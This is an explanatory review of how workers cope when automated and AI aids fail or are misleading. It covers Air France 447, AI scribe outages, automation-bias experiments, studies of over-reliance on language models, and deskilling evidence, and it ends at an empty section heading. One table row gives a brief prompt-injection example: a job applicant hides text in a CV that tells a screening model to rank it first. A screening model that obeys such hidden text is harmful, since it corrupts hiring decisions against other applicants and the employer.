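# Training workers to use AI systems reliably under adverse conditions: competencies, curricula and evidence

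## What are adverse conditions, and what is the worker's job in them?

Training workers to use AI reliably means teaching them to get sound results from systems that detect, diagnose, recommend or act on their behalf. Such a system is called an automated aid, whether or not it contains AI. Part of this training covers adverse conditions, in which the aid is failing, degraded or fed deceptive inputs, or the worker is stressed, rushed, tired, overloaded or surprised. Researchers have studied these conditions longest in aviation and process control, where people worked with automatic systems for decades before chatbots came into office use.

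The best-known case is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. On 1 June 2009 it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when, at 2:10:05 UTC, the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the seats. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigator, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

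The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

The original fault was small. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for 29 seconds. All three pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but they never connected it with what they were seeing. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and the investigators concluded that the noise had saturated the pilots' hearing. Two brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may also have led the crew to doubt the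 later one.

### What can go wrong on each side

Some of these problems were in the aircraft's systems, and some were in the state of the people flying it. Adverse conditions at work can likewise be in the systems workers use or in the workers' own state.

| Side | Condition | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Outage | A translator's drafting tool returns only error messages an hour before a deadline |
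| System | Degraded inputs | A scanner with a scratched lens feeds wrong counts to a stock-ordering system |
| System | Unfamiliar case | A fraud detector built on card payments meets a new kind of refund scheme |
| System | Silent error | A contract summary leaves out the termination clause and reads perfectly well |
| System | Deliberate manipulation | A job applicant hides text in a CV that instructs the screening model to rank it first |
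| Worker | Time pressure | A support agent has twenty seconds to send or change a drafted reply |
| Worker | Stress | An emergency dispatcher checks a suggested address while a caller screams |
| Worker | Fatigue | A nurse reads dose alerts in the eleventh hour of a night shift |
| Worker | Overload | A security analyst with time for sixty alerts receives four hundred |
| Worker | Surprise | A lane-keeping system switches off in the middle of a bend |

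How well a worker can respond to a system failure depends largely on whether it is visible, and silent errors are the hardest to notice. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports an evaluation of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Their notes were consistently poorer than those clinicians wrote, and thoroughness was among the weak points. A missing detail is hard to catch by reading the note, because a note with a gap looks much like a complete one.

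Workers can usually tell when an AI system has gone down. On Monday 27 April 2026, clinicians in Britain lost the AI note-taking tool Accurx Scribe for 95 minutes and went back to writing notes by hand. Accurx (2026) traced the failure to its supplier, Tandem Health, where a recent change had increased the memory a database needed for each request. When demand rose that morning, the database ran out of memory, and the sign-in service that depended on it began to issue invalid credentials. Accurx rated the clinical risk as moderate. Its main concern was that a doctor relying on the tool in a complex consultation might take no other notes and so leave something important out of the patient's record.

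This account comes from the vendor and slightly overstates the safeguards. The vendor counts the error message as one, arguing that nobody who saw it could believe the tool was recording. But clinicians who were mid-consultation saw a different message, which suggested that their internet connection was slow. The vendor also relies on clinicians' training in keeping notes as they go, a habit that many of them presumably formed before they had a scribe.

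A partial failure can be more awkward than a complete one. Accurx (2026) reported that on 4 September the same tool delivered notes late for nearly four hours because a transcription supplier was performing badly. The recordings were safe. A clinician in that position has to decide whether to wait for the notes or start writing her own, whereas in a complete failure she would know she had to write them.

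Such interruptions are common. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Seventeen of the providers supply foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. These 17 had 709 disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between an hour and a day, or roughly two a month per provider. Wu also tracked people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number releasing a new program fell to about two thirds of normal, while programs already running kept trading.

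There is less evidence on what people do while an AI system is unavailable. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without language models. Participants put tasks off, accepted rougher writing and underestimated how long things would take. An unplanned outage would probably be harder on them, because they had volunteered and knew what was coming. One said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment to do.

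One participant preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over consulting another person. A fallback is a way of doing the work when the aid is unavailable or untrustworthy, and a second chatbot may be unavailable at the same time as the first. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that some of the Grok disruptions lasted about three and a half hours and found no public confirmation of a common cause. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

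Conditions that are difficult for an AI system can also overload the workers who support it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals on a scale that Waymo's driverless taxis had not met before. Waymo has human "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the driving software when it encounters particular situations, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog formed, and late answers added to the congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists at least three vehicles that hindered emergency services, with a 40-minute delay to one ambulance. On these accounts, the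 difficulty was the number of requests, not the quality of the agents' answers.

### Three jobs

The clinicians, fleet response agents and pilots were doing different work. A clinician who reads and signs a drafted note is using an aid's advice, and her job is to judge evidence. Nothing goes into the record until she accepts it, and if the aid fails, she loses help but keeps control.

A fleet response agent supervises a system that acts. The vehicle is already on the road, so a correct answer that arrives late may be worth little. The job depends on the agent's attention and on having few enough vehicles to watch. Taking over is a different job because the worker has to do the task personally, often at short notice, starting from whatever state the system was in when it stopped.

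One person can pass through all of these in under a minute. The crew of flight 447 were supervising an autopilot until 2:10:05, when they had to take over from it. At 2:10:47 the flight director, a set of crossbars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, came back on the displays after dropping out. The co-pilot now had advice to use as well, but it was bad advice, because the crossbars called for a climb.

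### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Taking over is the job that people get least chance to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this should be so, mainly with industrial process plants in mind. Her argument, in outline, has six steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and these tend to be the predictable ones.
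2. People keep what is left, chiefly watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong.
3. Stepping in takes manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both fade without use.
4. Automation has removed the daily work in which people used to exercise them.
5. The call to step in comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than the old routine did.
6. Operators of automated systems therefore need more training than before, and the most reliable systems, where people hardly ever intervene, may need the most.

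Bainbridge wrote of the third step that an experienced operator changes a setting with very few moves and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. A former expert who has spent years watching may now perform like the novice. Knowledge also fades without use, since people recall most easily what they use often and retain little classroom theory without practice. A person who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

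Bainbridge thought that even operators who only monitor a system face these problems. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective watch on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

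Flight 447 fits the argument rather well. The BEA observed that after initial training a pilot is unlikely to meet an approaching stall more than a few times in a career, yet the safety model assumed that pilots would remain able to recognise one and respond. The co-pilot at the controls had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

Still, this argument rests on examples, and its third and fourth steps are empirical claims that later experiments on missed failures and measurements of skill loss have tested. Bainbridge allowed an exception to the fourth step where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of practice in their daily work. An AI office assistant that makes mistakes every day may be closer to that case than to an autopilot. Workers can also learn from using an aid. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support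 agents who, after several months with an AI assistant, kept their faster pace when it went down. However, speed on ordinary queries is weak evidence of how workers would handle the rare and difficult ones that worried Bainbridge.

Bainbridge also suggested that the automated plants of the time might be relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. The clinicians who went back to handwritten notes in April 2026 may, like those former operators, have been using skills from earlier manual work.

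### Relying too much and too little

One example helps distinguish the usual terms for what can go wrong when a person works with an aid. Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses an aid that screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and sometimes proposes a substitute, and that it is right on 98 of every 100 prescriptions.

Complacency is checking an automated aid less than its reliability warrants. Some reduction in checking is sensible, or the aid would save no time. But two errors in a hundred is a lot when the errors can kill, so a pharmacist who stops opening patients' records is complacent even in a week when the aid makes no mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. It can affect a pharmacist who does open the record and sees a reason for concern, but assumes the aid is right.

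Either habit can lead to two kinds of mistake. The pharmacist makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, she might dispense a blood thinner and an antibiotic that together cause bleeding after the aid raises no flag. She makes a commission error if she acts on the aid's wrong advice, such as by accepting a penicillin it proposes for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy.

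Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice, which a pharmacist may start doing after one bad scare. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A high overall score does not establish this, because a pharmacist who accepts everything from an aid that is right 98 times in 100 will score 98% without exercising any judgement.

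The co-pilot of flight 447 may have trusted one automated aid too much and, at the same time, another too little. The BEA thought it likely that he followed the flight director's crossbars without validating them, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching them off. That would be a commission error. He also seems to have discounted the stall warning, a correct warning from another automated aid. General advice to trust the automation less might have helped with the crossbars but made him even more likely to dismiss the stall warning. The investigators were cautious about all this because he never said aloud whether he believed the aircraft was stalling.

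## How well do people cope when an automated system fails?

Bainbridge used examples to argue that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems. About ten years later, psychologists at the Catholic University of America tested this idea by counting how many failures people caught in an automated aid.

### Watching an aid while doing something else

The first of these experiments appears in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They did two by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted from its normal position. The computer usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light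 stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The experimenters told participants that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, but also to concentrate on the other two tasks.

For some participants, the computer caught the same share of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, people with the changeable system caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%, while people with the constant system continued to catch few. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group, although both had done equally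 well when they practised by hand.

People monitored a system that consistently missed 7 of every 16 faults no better than one that consistently missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, because people who see the same behaviour in every block form a view of the system early and stop revising it. The lack of difference between the two constant levels is weaker evidence, since each level had only about six people.

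Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's journal article *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) covers two experiments with 40 people in all and reports that the problem began at about 20 minutes. The problem arose when people had other work to do at the same time, as most people who supervise an aid at work do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability.

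### Silence and wrong advice

These experiments had no group that worked without an aid throughout, so they could not show how many failures people would have missed anyway. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared people working with and without an aid in a report for NASA. In the first study of Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

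Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all events mattered equally, but the students would have done better without it if the events where it failed mattered more than about twice as much as the rest.

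Workers need different habits to avoid omission errors and commission errors. When an aid fails to flag a problem, the worker has no cue to look, so she has to check the instruments on a schedule of her own. Wrong advice does give her a cue, and she has to compare it with other evidence before she acts. Even with that cue, and with a reliable gauge or map on the same screen, these students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions.

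Underrating the aid did not protect them either. They guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed its directions.

### What happens when the aid does more of the work

Designers can choose how much of a job to automate, and it seems plausible that people cope worse with a failure when the aid has been doing more. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested this with 56 engineering students in Berlin. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair, and keep oxygen levels and other conditions steady until it was complete.

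One group of 14 students did all of this by hand. The other three groups had aids that automated different amounts of the job. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. By then the students had trained on the system for a day and passed a test on its faults, and the experimenters had warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

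| What the aid did | Average time to order the correct repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who misdiagnosed the final fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis, listed the actions and carried them out on approval | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |
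| No aid | Longer | Longer | 1 of 14 |

In normal operation, students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of ordinary faults correctly, against 91% for those without one, and found the work less demanding. The fullest aid brought the biggest gains, including an unplanned one. Students using it accepted diagnoses sooner, even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses. They also skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults.

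When the aids were removed in the last block, students could still diagnose faults, and did so faster than at the start. The two groups that had carried out the actions themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen steady since the first block, while the group whose aid had done it for them had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this weak evidence that the aid harmed the skill, and it came after only two hours of automated work. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no lasting harm after ten-minute spells of automation. Neither experiment could show how months of use affect a skill.

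People who did more of the work by hand were not visibly less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Between a third and a half of each aided group followed it. The difference between the aids was not significant, but with groups of 14, only a large difference would have been detectable. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice in flight. With either aid, pilots made better decisions than they did unaided when its information was right, and worse ones when it was wrong. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response than with the one that only identified where the ice was. Pilots followed the wrong advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

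### The first failure

People seem most vulnerable the first time an aid fails them. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the fullest of the three aids. Half of the students saw it make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave all the students either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one at the end. Nine of the 44 students meeting their first failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one.

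The length of the reliable run mattered less than the researchers had expected. Among students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after twenty. That difference is the opposite of what they predicted, and too small to mean much. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a first failure is dangerous, but not that it becomes more dangerous the later it comes. However, the longest wait before a failure was two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects build up over months or years in a real job. Long reliable runs also matter because the more reliable an aid is, the more of its users will never have seen it fail.

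One early mistake by the aid sharply reduced students' trust in it, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the session they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. An employer who asks workers how far they trust an aid may therefore learn little about how well they check it.

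*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in trust among 50 people, who trusted automated driving less after four short trips in a simulated self-driving car than before them. On every trip the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely without announcing it, and on two trips a visual warning then told the driver to brake. Whether a warning appeared affected drivers' trust during the trips more than the amount of traffic did. The car failed on every trip, so these drivers soon had reason to expect a failure, and the study therefore provides little evidence about someone whose car has behaved well for a year.

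### Inattention or a sensible economy?

Parasuraman and Manzey, who worked on many of these experiments, explain the results mainly by attention. Their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap. When several tasks compete, people withdraw attention from the one the aid is handling. They may then fail to look at the gauge, or fail to weigh it properly against the aid's advice. The review reported both problems in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit of an early failure that Manzey and colleagues measured two years later.

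Some evidence for this account comes from people who checked the diagnosis and still got it wrong. In the first Berlin experiment, 18 students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was false. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

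In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of these had not checked fully. Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Three of these four said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it had been far too low. The other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. These numbers are very small, but only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble recalling the readings.

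Moray and Inagaki (2000), as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that calling operators "complacent" blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system. An operator who checks a reliable aid less may also be sensibly saving effort.

A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from an undetected error, expressed as time, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a pharmacist's aid is wrong on 2 prescriptions in 100, and that opening a patient's record takes her one minute and reveals nine errors in ten. If she counts an undetected error as equal to 1,000 lost minutes, each check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 minutes on average, well above the minute it takes. If the aid improved until it was wrong once in 2,000 prescriptions,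 a check would save less than half a minute and would no longer be worth making. A pharmacist who followed the rule perfectly would still miss an occasional error, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency.

Some of the evidence fits this view. During the first Berlin experiment, students stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the essential ones, so they seem to have learned to check efficiently. Participants in the earlier flight simulation were arguably also following an instruction to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

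But saving effort cannot fully explain poor monitoring. Some of those people still watched poorly when *p* was 7 in 16. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and found that it was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When applied to existing data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. This conclusion depends on how heavily the model penalises a missed fault, which participants may have judged differently. Saving effort is an even weaker explanation for the students who looked without seeing, because they made the full effort of checking while their *d* was close to zero. It seems likely that people's sense of effort governs how often they check and that attention governs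 how well they do it.

### When the aid is an AI model

In most recent studies of AI advice, people judge one answer at a time, so the findings apply more to wrong advice than to a system that stops giving advice. People using a language model also often could not have answered the question alone. The older experiments largely avoided this problem, since the Berlin students could diagnose faults well by hand.

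Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The model got 31% of the questions wrong. On 8.9% of all questions, the model was wrong but most of the people who answered without AI were right, so they could have corrected fewer than a third of its errors. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the rest would probably be harder for a lay person to spot.

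The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and they noticed that people fixed on the first answer and discounted the second even when the second was correct. But when the model was wrong, people failed to benefit from its suggestions rather than doing measurably worse than they had without help, which is a milder problem.

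*AI Knows Best?* offers clearer evidence of harm, because its participants judged comparable items with and without AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to decide whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for 16 of every 20 labels to be right. The table averages results across the four versions of the task in which people saw the AI's label, with or without explanations.

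| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Lay people without AI | Lay people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on items the AI got wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Wrong on items the AI got right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 72% | 71% | 76% |

Tutors and lay participants were both wrong about half the time on the difficult items before any AI was involved. Bad advice then raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for lay participants. Not every wrong answer that matched the AI's label can therefore be blamed on the AI.

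Tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong labels than lay participants did, but they also rejected more of its right ones. They accepted 82% of its right labels and 70% of its wrong ones, a gap of 12 points, compared with 10 for lay participants. Tutors were more sceptical of the AI's advice overall, but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Since the AI was usually right, this scepticism lowered their scores. In a typical set of 20 labels, they caught about one of the AI's four errors and rejected nearly three of its 16 correct answers. Accepting every label would have given a score of 80%, higher than either group's.

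These tutors are a poor test of deep expertise because they were 22 years old on average and, without AI, judged the praise no better than the lay participants did. A specialist who clearly outperforms lay people unaided might recognise more of the AI's mistakes.

Explanations did little to help people tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. In the tutoring study, written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's label whether it was right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, especially when they saw the prediction alone. Adding explanations increased their reliance, largely on the incorrect predictions, and barely changed their overall accuracy.

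Two findings from older automation have thus reappeared with language models. An aid that is usually right raises people's overall score, but when its advice is wrong, they can do worse than they would alone. These studies did not comparably test the decline in watching after 20 minutes or the effect of a first failure. In the tutoring task, for instance, people made quick, separate judgements, and the AI made four mistakes in every set of 20. Supervising an AI agent through an afternoon of mostly faultless work is much closer to watching the gauges than to that task.

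### Time pressure

Participants in the tutoring study had no time limit, and Chen and colleagues wondered whether a busy teacher working late at night would skip the explanations and accept the label. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. It measured how far 28 participants moved from their own first assessment towards the AI's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase. Participants who were more confident before seeing the advice tended to rely on it less, and those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more.

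Moving towards the AI's answer is an improvement when the answer is right, so a higher score on this scale does not necessarily mean more mistakes. A higher score also does not settle the argument about complacency. Both explanations predict that a rushed person will rely more on the aid, because she has less attention to spare and each check takes up a larger share of her time.

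## What skills fade when AI does the task every day?

The Berlin students worked with an aid for two hours, while a doctor or programmer may use one every day for years. Bainbridge feared that people would lose their own skill over such long use. This is usually called deskilling, but the term covers three situations that need different remedies. An expert may lose a skill. A newcomer may never acquire it, because the aid has done the task since her first day. Someone may also keep the skill but pay less attention when working without the aid. An employer cannot tell from one low score which of these has happened.

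### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

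*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the system on randomly chosen days. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The same 19 doctors performed the examinations in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

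The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Only four doctors improved. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* presents this as reassuring, since cancers and large polyps are easier to spot, but there were too few cases to detect a modest change in either direction.

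### What else changed that winter

The random assignment determined only which patients had AI once the system was in place. All four centres started using AI within three weeks of one another, so anything else that changed at about that time could account for the fall.

In one large change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and for more than a third of all patients the records gave no reason for the examination. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raised the problem of remaining differences between patients and noted that the study had no withdrawal times,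 which show how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

The results from individual centres are also hard to interpret. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, while one of the weaker centres fell by less than a point. The best doctors may have lost the most skill, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones.

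With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. But the rate with AI could also have been lower because that winter's patients had fewer adenomas.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept that something changed in the doctors but dispute that it was a loss. They call it "skill reallocation": doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. In their view this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In the reply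 printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as hypothesis-generating.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) outlines a study that could distinguish a loss of skill from the effects of changes in patients or working conditions. Teams would receive the tool in a random order until all had it. Researchers would test everyone's expertise beforehand and again later, with the tool removed. A change in patients or working conditions would affect all the teams at once, whereas a loss of skill should appear first in the teams that had used the tool longest.

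### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
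|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The less experienced doctors showed an apparent gain after AI, which disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a gain of about two.

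The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's senior researchers, suggest that the harm may be real but temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, so giving it up would have changed little. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some disliked its sound signal.

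The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline, and those who started with high rates improved. Their improvement is more notable because regression to the mean would have lowered their rates, but three years of ordinary experience may explain it. The research team included developers of the AI system.

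A letter on the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. Such distraction would be a serious fault in AI-assisted examinations, but it would not show that doctors' unaided skill declined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak for now.

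### Pilots' hands and pilots' heads

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and flight director both off.

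The pilots had retained their hand-flying skills well. When flying manually, they mostly kept to the assigned course and altitude but sometimes missed the assigned speed. They were rusty in the busiest phase, the climb after an abandoned landing. During that climb, in one of the manual conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and advances the route from one point to the next. Without it, the pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart, which none of them ever practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment and reach the first beacon, so they remembered how to operate it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published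 heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the alerts that would have identified them. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not work out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on it, yet 12 followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed display was wrong, the kind of fault that began the flight 447 accident, 15 of 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

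Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing strange faults. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure forgetting. They trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The trainees' control of the aircraft was largely intact, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

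This distinction is useful for other jobs too. A doctor using an AI system for colonoscopy still steers the camera, but the system does part of the work of spotting abnormalities. A programmer using a coding assistant still types requests, but the assistant does much of the reasoning. In both cases the worker may look as fluent as ever at the tasks they still do each day, and a supervisor could easily mistake that fluency for skill at the whole job.

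### How fast skills fade

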